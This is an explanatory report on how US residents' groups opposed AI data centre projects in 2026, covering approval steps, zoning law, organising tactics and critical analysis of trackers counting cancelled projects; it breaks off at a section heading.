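# How local groups blocked AI data centre projects in the United States in 2026, and which tactics worked

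## How a data centre gets approved, and where it can be stopped

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that holds computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Companies now want much larger ones for artificial intelligence. *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* (Nichols, 2025) reports that utilities used to connect large sites at 20 to 50 megawatts (MW) and now receive requests for 300 to 1,000 MW for a single campus. A 300 MW site running around the clock uses about as much electricity in a year as 250,000 American homes. Sites this large are usually called "hyperscale". Laws and planners set different thresholds for the term; *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals* (Great Plains Institute, 2026), a guide for local governments, uses 100 MW.

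In 2026 residents' groups across the United States fought proposed AI data centres, and dozens of projects ended or stalled. What a group could achieve depended a good deal on which official decisions a project still needed and whether the people making them were free to refuse. A lever is a decision that a project depends on and that residents can influence. The number of levers ranges from several to almost none, depending on the project.

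### Why residents object, and what supporters offer

Gallup first asked Americans about local data centres in a survey of 2–18 March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed building one for AI where they live. Of all respondents, 48% were strongly opposed and 7% were strongly in favour. Gallup took the wording from its question about nuclear power plants. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has not exceeded 63% since 2001.

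The exact level of opposition is less certain than those figures suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed in a survey that also ended in March, rising to 61% in June and July. Gallup asked specifically about data centres for AI, which might explain part of the 22-point gap in March, but probably not all of it.

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, including traffic and better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Bills can rise because utilities may have to build power plants and transmission lines for a data centre, and without rules that assign the cost to the new customer, other customers can end up paying part of it.

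Evaporative cooling can take hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day. Many newer designs use little or no water on site, but they tend to use more electricity, and the Great Plains Institute attributes roughly three quarters of the industry's water use to the power plants that supply it. Neighbours often mind the constancy of a data centre's hum more than its volume, as the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Getting It Right* (2026) points out, but most noise ordinances limit only volume.

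Supporters mostly cite economic benefits. Gallup found that 55% of people who favoured a local data centre expected jobs. Construction jobs can last years, but there are fewer permanent ones. Rogers, Ota and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Infrastructure Equation*, a report on Georgia, that a data centre may not employ hundreds of people on site, but argue that the jobs are skilled and well paid, and that nearby computing capacity attracts other technology firms. Tax revenue can be very large for a small place. Levy (2026) reported in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* that one proposed project in Matthews, North Carolina, would have funded half the city's budget. The revenue depends on the state, because communities in Virginia can tax the servers, which owners replace regularly, but those in Ohio and Illinois cannot.

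### From land option to construction

A data centre needs approval from more than one agency. The table shows the steps for a typical hyperscale proposal on farmland. It draws on the Southern Environmental Law Center's guide, the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) and Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart of the Maryland process. Other states differ in the details, and several steps overlap.

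| Step | Who decides | Public hearing? | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land option | Landowner and developer | No | Decline to sell; ask officials what is planned |
| Early talks | Developer, officials, utility staff | No | File public-records requests |
| Annexation or rezoning | City council or county board, after advice from a planning commission | Yes, often two | Study the application, lobby, testify, fill the room |
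| Site plan | Usually planning staff | Usually not | Show where the plan breaks a written standard |
| Water and power | Utilities; sometimes a council or state regulator | Varies | Join the regulator's case; protest a water-right change |
| Air permit | State environmental agency | Comment period; in Utah a hearing only if the agency grants one | File technical comments; appeal |
| Tax incentive | Council or county board; legislature for state-wide exemptions | Varies | Lobby before the vote |
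| Construction | Building and fire officials | No | Report breaches of permit conditions |

A project usually starts with a private contract. *Legal and Property Rights Issues Associated with Data Centers* (McEowen, 2026) describes the typical approach. A consultant for an unnamed company offers a farmer several times the agricultural value of the land, wants a confidentiality agreement signed immediately, and proposes a three-year option. The option gives the developer the right to buy the land later, but no obligation, so it can check soil, power, water and zoning before paying for the land.

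One owner's refusal to sell may not stop a data centre. Fortune (2026) reported that a Kentucky family turned down $26 million for its farm. The company assembled land from willing neighbours and applied to rezone more than 2,000 acres, and the planning commission approved the application. If the data centre is built, it will stand next to the farm.

Developers also talk to officials at this stage, often under non-disclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state, county, city and utility officials knew about a proposed campus for a year before the city released emails that confirmed it. Documents showing its full extent came out days before a rezoning vote, Levy reported, so residents had little time to prepare.

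The public formally takes part in the process at rezoning. A zoning ordinance divides a locality into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the list for an agricultural district does not include data centres, a developer who wants to build one there has to ask for the land to be moved to a different district. If the site is outside city limits and the developer wants city services, it may also ask the city to annex the land, which means extending the city's boundary to include it. A planning commission typically holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. The elected body then holds its own hearing and votes, and it does not have to follow the recommendation. The city council of San Marcos, Texas, turned down a $1.5 billion campus that its commission had recommended, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

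The site plan comes next and settles the layout. AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a contractors' guide, lists traffic, drainage, landscaping and noise among the things reviewers look at. Staff typically decide on site plans without a hearing, according to slides from the UNC School of Government, which trains local officials in North Carolina. Slow reviews can lead to lawsuits. In Hood County, Texas, developers of two campuses sued for automatic approval because the county had missed a 30-day deadline. KTTZ (2026) reported that a court rejected the claim after the defendants argued that the filings were not "development plans" under state law. The companies have indicated that they will appeal.

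Developers negotiate for water and power during the approval process. In Utah, state regulators review certain contracts for very large electricity users, but the law does not require public notice or a comment period for individual contracts. A data centre that buys water from an existing supplier generally needs no state water review. If it needs a new or changed water right, the public has 20 days to protest. Elected officials sometimes make the decision, as in The Dalles, Oregon, where the city council voted on the water agreement for Google's expansion. Securing power makes a site far more valuable, but one Chicago developer told Levy that power is "futile" without zoning.

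Air permits cover backup diesel generators and any gas turbines on site. Utah gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft permit, and some developers must first monitor the local air, which can add about a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center considers state and federal permits a weaker way to stop a project than zoning, because the officials are further removed from local voters, the project usually has local approval by then, and developers can often design projects to avoid triggering a review.

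Data centres can receive tax incentives from local or state government. A local abatement exempts all or part of a property's value from tax for some years, and a council or county board has to agree to it. New Albany, Ohio, gave one developer a 15-year, 100% abatement, which the National League of Cities' *Community Strategies to Address Data Center Development and Operation* (2025) cites as an example of trading tax revenue for community benefits. At the state level, a Kansas statute grants a 20-year sales tax exemption to data centres with capital costs above $250 million, and a town meeting cannot withhold it. Refusing a local abatement makes a project more expensive but does not forbid it, so the developer may still build.

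Little is left to decide about a data centre once construction starts. On the Maryland chart, rezoning, the preliminary plan and the site plan take 30 to 51 months in total if a developer completes them one after another, while grading and building permits together take three to five months. Uptime Intelligence, which studies the industry for its operators, says cancellations typically come very early, during land acquisition, zoning and planning. Its evidence is thin, a list of eight American projects from the first weeks of 2026, but it is consistent with how the approval process works.

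### Decisions that officials can refuse, and decisions they cannot

*Types of Development Decisions* (Lovelady, 2021) sets out the distinction in land-use law that is most useful for the rest of this subject. It covers North Carolina, and most states have something similar.

A rezoning is a legislative decision, so the elected board may weigh whatever it thinks serves the community, including the anger of hundreds of constituents. It cannot act arbitrarily or for reasons unrelated to land use, but courts defer to it heavily. In Matthews, the mayor told the developers that they faced unanimous defeat, and they pulled the project from the agenda. He said public messages ran "999 to one against" and that anyone who voted yes would have lost their seat. A governing body can generally also refuse an annexation or tax abatement simply because it does not want the deal.

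Approval is an administrative decision if the zoning code already allows data centres in the district. The use is then "by right", and planning staff must issue a permit if the application meets written standards on matters such as height and setbacks. Elected officials may not even know about the application, and they have no vote on it, so protest at a council meeting cannot change the decision. Nichols warns that a campus drawing 100 MW or more can be approved on the same terms as a warehouse.

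Special use permits, which some codes require for data centres, fall somewhere in between, and the process varies a lot by state. In North Carolina the board acts rather like a court. It hears sworn testimony, and it must approve the permit if the applicant proves that the project meets the standards and opponents offer only general fears. An acoustics expert can win that hearing, but a visible show of opposition, such as the matching T-shirts that the Southern Environmental Law Center recommends for public hearings in general, cannot. In Virginia the elected body often decides these permits itself after an ordinary public hearing. It can impose conditions on a permit, such as a reasonable limit on water use, without the applicant's consent, whereas in a rezoning it can only accept conditions that the developer volunteers. Pressure on a permit may therefore well lead to a quieter data centre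 rather than a rejection.

Many older zoning codes don't mention data centres, so planners have to decide whether one counts as a warehouse, a light-industrial use or a utility. If they choose a category that the district already allows, the project doesn't need a public vote. Harrisonburg, Virginia, used to allow data centres by right but now requires a special permit with hearings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures on data centres, and dated 33 of them to 2026. The sample is not exhaustive, but requiring a special permit was one of the common changes.

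Some local governments lack the power to refuse a data centre. Under Dillon's Rule, a locality has only the powers that its state expressly grants, and a state can also pre-empt local decisions. Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. When Hill County temporarily halted data centre projects, a developer sued for $100 million, and the commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after passing it, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. They replaced it with a checklist for developers.

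### Why timing matters

Even if residents persuade their council to change the rules, the new rules may not apply to the project that prompted them. A developer who has gone far enough under the old rules can acquire vested rights, a legal entitlement to finish the project under those rules. According to the law firm Vorys, rights vest in some states when the developer files a complete application or receives a permit, while other states require both an approval and substantial spending or other commitments made in good-faith reliance on that approval.

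The decisive step in an approval might be as small as a letter confirming the zoning, as in Chatham County, North Carolina. ECO TIP West, a land developer, had a 750 MW project on land that the county had long zoned for heavy industry. In October 2025 Duke Energy, the electricity utility, wanted proof of the zoning. The developer's lawyer emailed the county attorney one morning to say that the project would lose its place in the queue for power unless the county provided a letter by 5:30 pm. The county issued a document that day and an addendum the next, confirming that data processing was a by-right use on the site. In February 2026 the county commissioners adopted a 12-month moratorium.

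ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) asks a court to declare the project exempt from the moratorium. The company argues that the October document was a development permit, that its rights vested immediately, and that it had spent over $11 million in reliance on this and other approvals. The county had titled the document a "Zoning Interpretation", and much of the case may depend on whether an interpretation counts as a permit. The document that could exempt the project came out of a two-day exchange between lawyers and planning staff, without a hearing, more than three months before the moratorium vote.

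Residents of East Whiteland Township, Pennsylvania, mobilised even later. The zoning board there had allowed a data centre in 2018 and the township supervisors had approved the plans in 2024, with little public attention. Opposition grew quickly when the developers asked to add 600,000 square feet. The developers dropped the expansion and returned to the approved plan. Neighbours then appealed against the earlier approvals, but in June 2026 a county judge dismissed both appeals as too late, one of them by eight years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The protests may well have kept the campus from growing, but they did not overturn the existing approvals. Another neighbour's case was still pending.

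A court can overturn an approval after it is granted. Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned more than 2,000 acres for the Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centres and 14 substations. A homeowners' association worried about noise and the environment sued, along with others, and the state's Court of Appeals voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper notice of the public hearings, News From The States reported. Such a defect does not by itself stop a county from advertising the hearings correctly and voting again.

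## What organisers say worked

In *How Communities Are Fighting AI Data Centers and Winning*, published by the news site Truthout on 15 October 2026, Hayes (2026) interviewed Saul Levin about local campaigns against data centres. Levin said, "There's so much power in this fight." They discussed the unlikely coalitions behind the campaigns, the tactics groups share, and efforts by politicians and companies to override local communities.

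Levin used to direct campaigns and politics for the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labour and social justice groups that closed at the end of 2025. He now hosts *The Hum*, a podcast of interviews with people who oppose data centres. He also started a group chat for them on the encrypted messaging app Signal, which had about 350 members in 40 states by June 2026 (Yoder, *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe*, 2026). Levin has probably heard from more local campaigns than almost anyone, but he is also an advocate for them.

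His most detailed advice comes from an article he co-wrote in July, Rogers, Levin and Eubanks (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. For day-to-day practice, a Truthout roundtable from April is more useful. Seidman (2026) questioned three organisers:

- KeShaun Pearson leads Memphis Community Against Pollution in Tennessee, which is campaigning against the supercomputer sites of Elon Musk's company xAI.
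- Tricia Boehlke belongs to No Data Center in DeForest, which had just halted a project in a small Wisconsin town.
- Lee Ziesche belongs to the No Desert Data Center Coalition in Tucson, Arizona, which was still fighting a proposal known as Project Blue.

*How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people, conducted between July and September for a University of Pittsburgh study. Many people in the local groups had never tried to influence local government before.

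### Finding a proposal early

Ziesche said that developers have usually been working on a project for years by the time residents hear about it, and wished the Tucson group had known sooner. Residents who find out before the rezoning vote can still contest the rezoning. Ziesche advised watching planning boards meticulously, and Boehlke's first recommendations were to go to public meetings and file records requests as soon as possible.

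Rogers, Levin and Eubanks write that almost every successful campaign begins with research, which also motivates other people to help. Residents can read planning applications, request public records and talk to people who have fought similar companies, none of which takes specialist skills. The groups in the Pittsburgh study also gathered their own evidence, using phone recordings, screenshots and drones.

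Seattle's groups began holding panel discussions on data centres in autumn 2025, before anyone had publicly announced a large one in the city. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, reports that some of the organisers expected to help towns in central Washington instead. In April 2026 news broke that four companies wanted to build at least five large data centres in Seattle, and in June the city council unanimously passed a moratorium. The head start presumably helped, but it's hard to know how much. The five projects would have needed about a third as much power as the whole city uses on a typical day, which might have alarmed people anyway.

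### Packing hearings

Most of the methods organisers describe are ways of getting people to attend meetings. Pearson's group knocked on doors and talked to shoppers in grocery store car parks. Boehlke's group opened its Facebook page to the public and gained 4,400 followers, and local businesses put up signs. In Tucson, volunteers handed out flyers at every festival and made short videos, and Ziesche says around 900 people came to some meetings. The Tucson group also held its own events because it considered the official public meetings propaganda.

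Organisers want people to speak at hearings as well as attend them. One interviewee told Totoni and colleagues that having public comments on the record "is huge". Ziesche thought it helped to make officials "a little uncomfortable", and said that plenty of people in Tucson stood up and yelled when they believed they were being lied to. Boehlke recommended talking to board members individually, because they mostly hear from staff. This is sensible before a rezoning vote, but it can backfire where a board acts like a court when deciding a special use permit, because an undisclosed private conversation can be grounds for challenging the decision.

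Turnout matters most when elected officials are free to reject a project, as they were in Matthews, North Carolina. In Memphis, Pearson said, the campaign had to get a resolution passed before it could have its first public hearing on an air pollution permit. Ziesche advises new groups to work out who locally "has the ability to say 'no'". This is probably the most useful suggestion in the roundtable, because the answer determines whether turnout can change the decision.

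People in the industry also treat local opposition as a serious obstacle. Fortune reported in January that the industry's allies were urging developers to talk to the public earlier and support community initiatives. A representative of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said companies were discussing how to do "a better job of community engagement".

### Petitions and mass emails

Every participant in the Pittsburgh study reported using the usual tools for turnout, such as petitions, yard signs and email lists. One organiser sent out a weekly press release listing the places where people could sign, hoping local media would print them.

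An ordinary petition only shows officials how many people object. A petition for a referendum or a recall can force a public vote if it has enough valid signatures, so mistakes matter much more. Some groups checked their paper petitions page by page.

Seattle is the largest example of written pressure. Rogers, Levin and Eubanks say that residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it passed the moratorium. The council has nine members, so if each resident emailed all of them, fewer than 11,000 people wrote. That would still be a lot of people for a land-use question. The vote was unanimous, but the number of emails can't show how many votes they changed.

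### Coalitions across party lines

Organisers agree most strongly on the value of a broad coalition. Levin told Yoder that people join for different reasons, such as climate change, a dislike of AI or the look of the building, but "all of us think this is a bad project". Gallup's polling makes this plausible, since 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their area. Conservatives often object to tax breaks for developers and progressives to environmental damage, according to an April opinion piece in Common Dreams, while higher electricity prices worry both.

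According to Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, companies prepare for the "usual suspects" and are less prepared for church groups, sports clubs or zoo staff. They mention farmers in central Oregon who drove tractors to city hall, and teachers, parents and IT workers in Apex, North Carolina, who together defeated a data centre. Campaigns also need broad coalitions to win support outside liberal areas. Lauren Redfield of Washington AI Resistance, a volunteer group, said that votes from the liberal coast would not be enough even in Washington State, and most data centres are proposed for rural areas.

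Some coalitions grew out of older campaigns. Pearson's group has been meeting with its allies since 2020, when they fought an oil pipeline. In Tucson, communities with contaminated water had been organising for decades. Volunteers in DeForest had less to build on, so they brainstormed about who they knew and used a survey to find people with relevant experience.

Ziesche suggested that a broad coalition choose three or four arguments that would move both residents and the officials who can stop the project. Water was the obvious one in a desert city. Social Change Lab, a research group where Rogers works, tested 11 arguments about the harms of AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 participants. Environmental impacts were the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and human extinction came last. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. The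 trial measured willingness to act against AI's harms in general, so it can help a group choose arguments for its leaflets, but it doesn't show that those arguments will defeat a rezoning.

### Sharing tactics between towns

Boehlke's group contacted other groups in Wisconsin and formed a statewide coalition with them. Totoni and colleagues found similar arrangements elsewhere, with a small core group, usually of people who know each other personally, and a wider network that answers questions and discusses strategy. Groups also copy ordinances from each other's websites, which saves a lot of work for volunteers, who may struggle to find professional help. One interviewee called between 55 and 70 lawyers, and most didn't answer.

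Some groups pass on advice after their own campaign ends. Peaceful Peculiar, a campaign in Peculiar, Missouri, defeated a data centre proposed by the developer Diode Ventures, and Futurism's *Big Trouble* describes how organisers record and share the plans behind such campaigns. National organisations also publish guides. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has a policy toolkit, *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, for stopping or restricting data centres through local and state rules.

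Groups can't always copy a tactic that worked elsewhere, because local governments have different legal powers. An ordinance that works in a city with full zoning powers is of little use to a county without them. Advice on recruiting neighbours should transfer more easily.

### Using one win to seek a wider rule

Rogers, Levin and Eubanks describe the two most common wins, stopping a single project and passing a moratorium or ban, as reactive and insufficient. They want groups to use the time a moratorium gives them to get stronger regulation and eventually investment in things that residents prefer. Their example is New Brunswick, New Jersey, where officials started planning a public park after residents defeated a data centre.

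Their clearest example of a local fight leading to a national rule is from the Netherlands. Meta wanted to build a 200 MW data centre outside the town of Zeewolde, and the town council approved it in December 2021. Campaigners had also been lobbying the national parliament, which could block the sale of the state-owned part of the site. Within months the government paused new hyperscale projects and the Dutch Senate blocked the land sale, and Meta had dropped the project by July 2022. The Netherlands then restricted data centres over 70 MW to two sites.

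Organisers in the United States are trying something similar with state legislatures and Congress. In June, more than 500 groups signed a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium. The Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, two of the largest American environmental organisations, did not sign. The Sierra Club wants to make data centres run on renewable energy and meet higher standards rather than stop them. A coalition writing a state or national law has to settle this disagreement, though neighbours fighting a single data centre can set it aside.

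### The protest days of 2026

Organisers also protested on a much larger scale. In July, HumansFirst, a group led by a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement, coordinated 142 rallies in 42 states. KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026) reported on 4 October that Washington AI Resistance and its allies had planned more than 20 events across the state for that day. The groups wanted the state to pause construction until it had rules on harm to residents and the environment.

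Protesters in Canada and the United States demonstrated on 3 October for a National Day of Protest. *Community rallies against the AI data centre* (Chiong, 2026) reports that people in Regina, Saskatchewan, marched against a hyperscale data centre already under construction. Organisers in Vancouver described the date as an international day of protest against AI as a whole.

None of these accounts ties a rally to the end of a particular project, and most of the events weren't meant to stop one. Calls for a statewide pause are aimed at the governor and legislature, and a national rally has no single permit to contest. The Common Dreams piece argues that local data centre fights succeed because they have a concrete target, such as a contract or an ordinance, whereas the No Kings rallies against President Trump had a symbolic goal. By that reasoning, a national day of protest lacks some of what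 makes the local campaigns effective.

Zeewolde offers a more direct test, because activists there protested against one project days before the council voted on it. Twenty members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion occupied the council building's public hall, and the council approved the data centre anyway. Protests may still recruit people who later attend hearings, or persuade officials that they could lose an election over the issue. Both effects are plausible, but they would be hard to trace to any one project.

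### How far to trust these accounts

Journalists and podcasters are more likely to interview people who won. Yoder describes Levin's podcast as a way of "highlighting successes", so a group that gave up early is unlikely to appear on it. The roundtable is less skewed because it includes Memphis, where Pearson's group first heard about one xAI site and now faces three. Pearson, Boehlke and Ziesche describe many of the same methods, but only Boehlke's group had clearly stopped its project by April. Timing and who had the power to refuse a project may explain the different results better than organising methods do.

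The Pittsburgh study has a related problem. All its participants reported using every type of communication channel except their own media, such as podcasts and blogs. If some of their groups lost, using the other channels can't be what set the winners apart, and if none did, the study has no losing groups for comparison. Totoni and colleagues say that winning communities share mutual trust and focus, which is believable, but losing groups may have plenty of both.

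The speakers also have a cause to advance, and some are raising money. Philip Eubanks, one of Levin's two co-authors, runs the Climate Emergency Fund, which has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into organising around data centres and AI. Their article asks other foundations to contribute. A community organiser in Indiana co-wrote the Pittsburgh article with two others. Data centres have become a new "fundraising pitch" for the large environmental groups, according to a summary of *A Better Way To Be Relevant* published by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The industry is not neutral either. Some of its members told Fortune that opponents spread falsehoods about water and air pollution, while organisers accuse developers of disinformation.

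Organisers know what they did, and much of it, such as meeting attendance, is easy to check. They usually know much less about why a developer left, since a company that can't get power or financing has little reason to tell its opponents. Their regrets are probably more reliable than their explanations of success, because they gain nothing by exaggerating regrets.

Groups can think they have won too soon. Tucson's council voted unanimously in August 2025 not to annex the land for Project Blue, and Ziesche later said in Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026), "We really thought we had won". A photograph in Messersmith-Glavin's *Everybody Hates Data Centers* shows people protesting near the project's construction site in May 2026.

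## What the counts of blocked projects show

National counts of stopped projects are a partial check on organisers' accounts, because people outside the campaigns compile them. Three organisations publish such counts, and all three recorded a sharp rise in 2025 or 2026. Their totals differ widely, mostly because they count different things, and none of the counts can show which tactic ended a project.

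### Three trackers and what they count

Data Center Watch, an initiative of the AI security firm 10a Labs, uses the broadest category, counting projects that local opposition has "blocked or delayed". Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 of them, worth about $130 billion, for January to March. That total includes both projects that have ended and projects that are only late, but the free summary doesn't give separate figures, and Data Center Watch charges for the project-level data. For April to June it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

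Headlines about blocked projects often omit that some were only delayed. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) uses "successfully blocked" in its headline but "blocked or delayed" in its text. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) also omits the delays from its headline.

Stan also gives Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups, which doubled in one quarter to 833 in 49 states by March. It grew only about 1% in the next quarter, to 843. That sudden slowdown is odd, and some of the earlier jump may have come from a more thorough search. The count measures organising rather than results. In the first quarter there were 11 groups for every project listed as blocked or delayed.

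Heatmap Pro, a paid data service from the climate news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations that follow local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Of the 25, 21 came in the second half of the year. Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 20 followed in the first quarter of 2026. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) described that quarter as a record. Heatmap's most recent update, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), reported in October that projects worth at least $260 billion had been cancelled since January, with about half of that value cancelled between July and September.

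The third tracker belongs to Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Relae's July study of its list included only AI projects, generally those of at least 100 MW, and the later counts presumably follow the same rule.

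| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed by local opposition | 48 ($156 billion) | Q1: 75 ($130 billion); Q2: 45 ($68 billion) |
| Heatmap Pro | Projects cancelled after local opposition | 25 | Q1: more than 20; January to September: at least $260 billion |
| Relae | AI projects stopped by community opposition | Q3 only: 7 | Q3 only: 16 ($64 billion) |

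Data Center Watch counted 48 blocked or delayed projects in 2025, while Heatmap Pro counted 25 blocked ones. For the first quarter of 2026, the counts were 75 and more than 20. If both lists covered the same projects, about half of the 2025 cases and perhaps 70% of the early 2026 cases were only delayed. The lists don't match exactly, so these shares are guesses, but they suggest that most of the 75 projects were not "successfully blocked".

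### Why 75, 45 and 16 do not form a trend

The three quarterly figures for 2026 can't be compared directly, because the third-quarter figure of 16 comes from a different tracker with a much narrower definition. The 79% fall over six months is therefore not evidence that opposition collapsed. By Relae's own count, the third-quarter figure was more than twice as high as a year earlier, and Heatmap found that cancellations were accelerating over the same months.

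The drop from 75 to 45 is harder to dismiss, because both numbers come from Data Center Watch. It might mean that opponents achieved less in the spring, that developers proposed fewer projects worth fighting, or that the first quarter was unusual. TechSpot reports that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter, so fewer than 90 large projects joined the list. That share would be remarkable if the list covered all new proposals, but much less so if Data Center Watch tends to notice projects when residents start to object.

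The quarterly figures look even more erratic in dollars. According to S&P Global, Data Center Watch found 20 delayed or cancelled projects worth about $100 billion in the second quarter of 2025. A year later it found more than twice as many projects, worth about a third less in total. A few giant proposals can determine a quarter's total value. The claim that early 2026 matched the whole of 2025 also depends on the measure, because the first quarter of 2026 had 27 more projects than all of that year, but they were worth $26 billion less.

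Comparisons are safer when they use one tracker's counts for the same period in different years. Data Center Watch's second-quarter count rose from 20 to 45, Relae's third-quarter count from 7 to 16, and Heatmap Pro's annual count from 6 to 25. All three more than doubled in a year. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Carbon Direct used both Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro to compile its list.

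Developers were also proposing many more data centres, so cancellations would probably have risen even if residents had become no better at stopping projects. Heatmap's researchers argued that cancellations grew faster than the industry did. According to Gizmodo, cancellations quadrupled in 2025, while electricity use by data centres rose by about 22%. But electricity use reflects data centres that already exist, so the number of new proposals would be a better comparison, and it could easily have grown by more than 22%.

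### Who ended the 16 projects

Of the 16 third-quarter projects in Relae's count, seven ended in formal denials, four in zoning bans and five in withdrawals by the developer, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). In a zoning ban, the local government changes its ordinance to prohibit data centres. Local governments therefore ended 11 of the 16 projects, or 69%, through denials and bans.

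That looks like a change from Relae's earlier data. In the July study, which covered January 2024 to mid-May 2026, the most common ending was a withdrawal. The third-quarter figures have no categories for stalled or revised projects, so this comparison leaves those projects out of the July data. Local governments ended 10 of the remaining 30 projects, or 33%.

The rise from 33% to 69% fits Relae's view that local governments are intervening more. But the numbers are small, and a denial differs little from a withdrawal. If three of the 11 developers who were denied had withdrawn before the vote, there would have been eight denials and eight withdrawals. Developers often withdraw because they expect to lose, and some do so to keep the right to reapply sooner. The change may partly reflect more developers choosing to risk a vote.

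The split supports Lee Ziesche's advice to work out who can refuse a project, since most of these projects ended with a decision by a body that had that power. But it can't show what persuaded the officials. A council might reject a rezoning because 500 people came to the hearing, because its planners advised against it, or because the site was obviously unsuitable.

### What the dollar totals add up

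Johnson gives Relae's running total since 2024 as "$271 million", but the figure must be in billions, since the third quarter alone accounts for $64 billion. Carbon Direct had counted more than $170 billion by mid-May 2026, and adding the third quarter makes $234 billion. That leaves a plausible remainder of about $37 billion for the second half of May, June and any later corrections.

Heatmap's estimate for the third quarter is about $130 billion, roughly twice Relae's $64 billion. Relae's total for almost three years is barely larger than Heatmap's for the first nine months of 2026. Relae's narrower definition must explain some of the difference. The rest may come from how each firm fills in missing values. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, according to Heatmap, and the others are often at the early stage when cancellations are most likely.

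Heatmap considers its total an undercount for that reason. But the total could equally overcount real investment, because an announced value is only what a developer said it hoped to spend. A developer can announce a $10 billion campus without a tenant, a power contract or a loan. Many campuses would also be built in phases over several years, and some of those phases might never go ahead. Heatmap compares its $260 billion with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expect to spend this year. The ratio of about a third is misleading because it compares many years of hoped-for spending by all kinds of developers with one year of planned spending by a few.

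Some of the dollar values given for projects measure different things. In Carbon Direct's July study, the value for Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia, is $39 million, which is the price of the land, while the value for a proposal in Monroe County, Georgia, is about $6 billion. The number of projects is a better measure of what residents achieved than the dollar value, although it counts small and enormous data centres equally.

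### Carbon Direct's study of 46 projects

The July study, Gutierrez's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), is the most detailed of these sources and includes its selection criteria. It covers 46 projects in 20 states that ended or stalled between 1 January 2024 and 15 May 2026, including 11 in Virginia, seven in Indiana and five in Texas. A project qualified if it was for AI and had adequate public documentation, and if community opposition was a "primary or substantial cause" of the outcome. Gutierrez left out projects that failed because of financing or grid connections, even where residents had also objected.

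This rule suits a study of how opposition works, but the study can't test whether opposition works, because Gutierrez had already judged that it stopped or stalled every project on the list. Some of those judgements were difficult, such as when a developer gave a business reason for leaving. Gutierrez still included those projects if organised opposition was clearly present and seemed decisive.

The list also includes some projects that moved. Gutierrez recorded a cancellation if a developer withdrew an application from one government and filed it with another. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal near Buckeye, Arizona, in 2024 and later pursued a different site in the Phoenix area. Only the first proposal is on the list. People near Buckeye got what they wanted, but the region may still get a data centre.

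#### How the projects ended

| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Developer withdrew before a formal vote | 20 |
| Stalled by a moratorium, court order, election result or unresolved rezoning | 14 |
| Formal denial | 7 |
| Withdrawn and revised in a modified form | 3 |
| Zoning ban | 3 |

These add up to 47, not 46. The same extra project seems to be included in the financial figures, where Gutierrez used values for 36 projects and found none for 11. A companion page, Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* (2026), gives 35 and 11. Gutierrez excluded one Oregon project because it ended in 2023, but it may have stayed in some of the tallies. The error is too small to affect the findings.

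More importantly, 17 projects had either stalled or come back in a modified form, so more than a third of the list might still be built. The study's summary nevertheless says that opposition led to "the cancellation of more than US$170 billion" in investment. That figure comes from the top of the main text's range of $137 billion to $172 billion, which includes stalled projects.

In the study, Gutierrez writes that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first months of 2026. Those figures add up to more than 51, so they can't come from the study's list of 46 projects. They are Heatmap Pro's figures, and the study doesn't independently confirm them.

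Gutierrez identifies six mechanisms behind the outcomes:

- informal grassroots organising
- amendments to local zoning ordinances
- formal denials by a commission or board
- moratoriums that led developers to withdraw
- rejections by state agencies
- court rulings, or election defeats of officials who supported a project

Most projects involved several of these, so the study can't rank them by effect. Most often, grassroots pressure built up and the developer withdrew before a vote. State agencies rejected projects least often, and only in unusual situations, such as when the site was on state-owned land. This fits the Southern Environmental Law Center's view that state permits are a weaker way to stop a project than zoning.

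#### The finding about transparency

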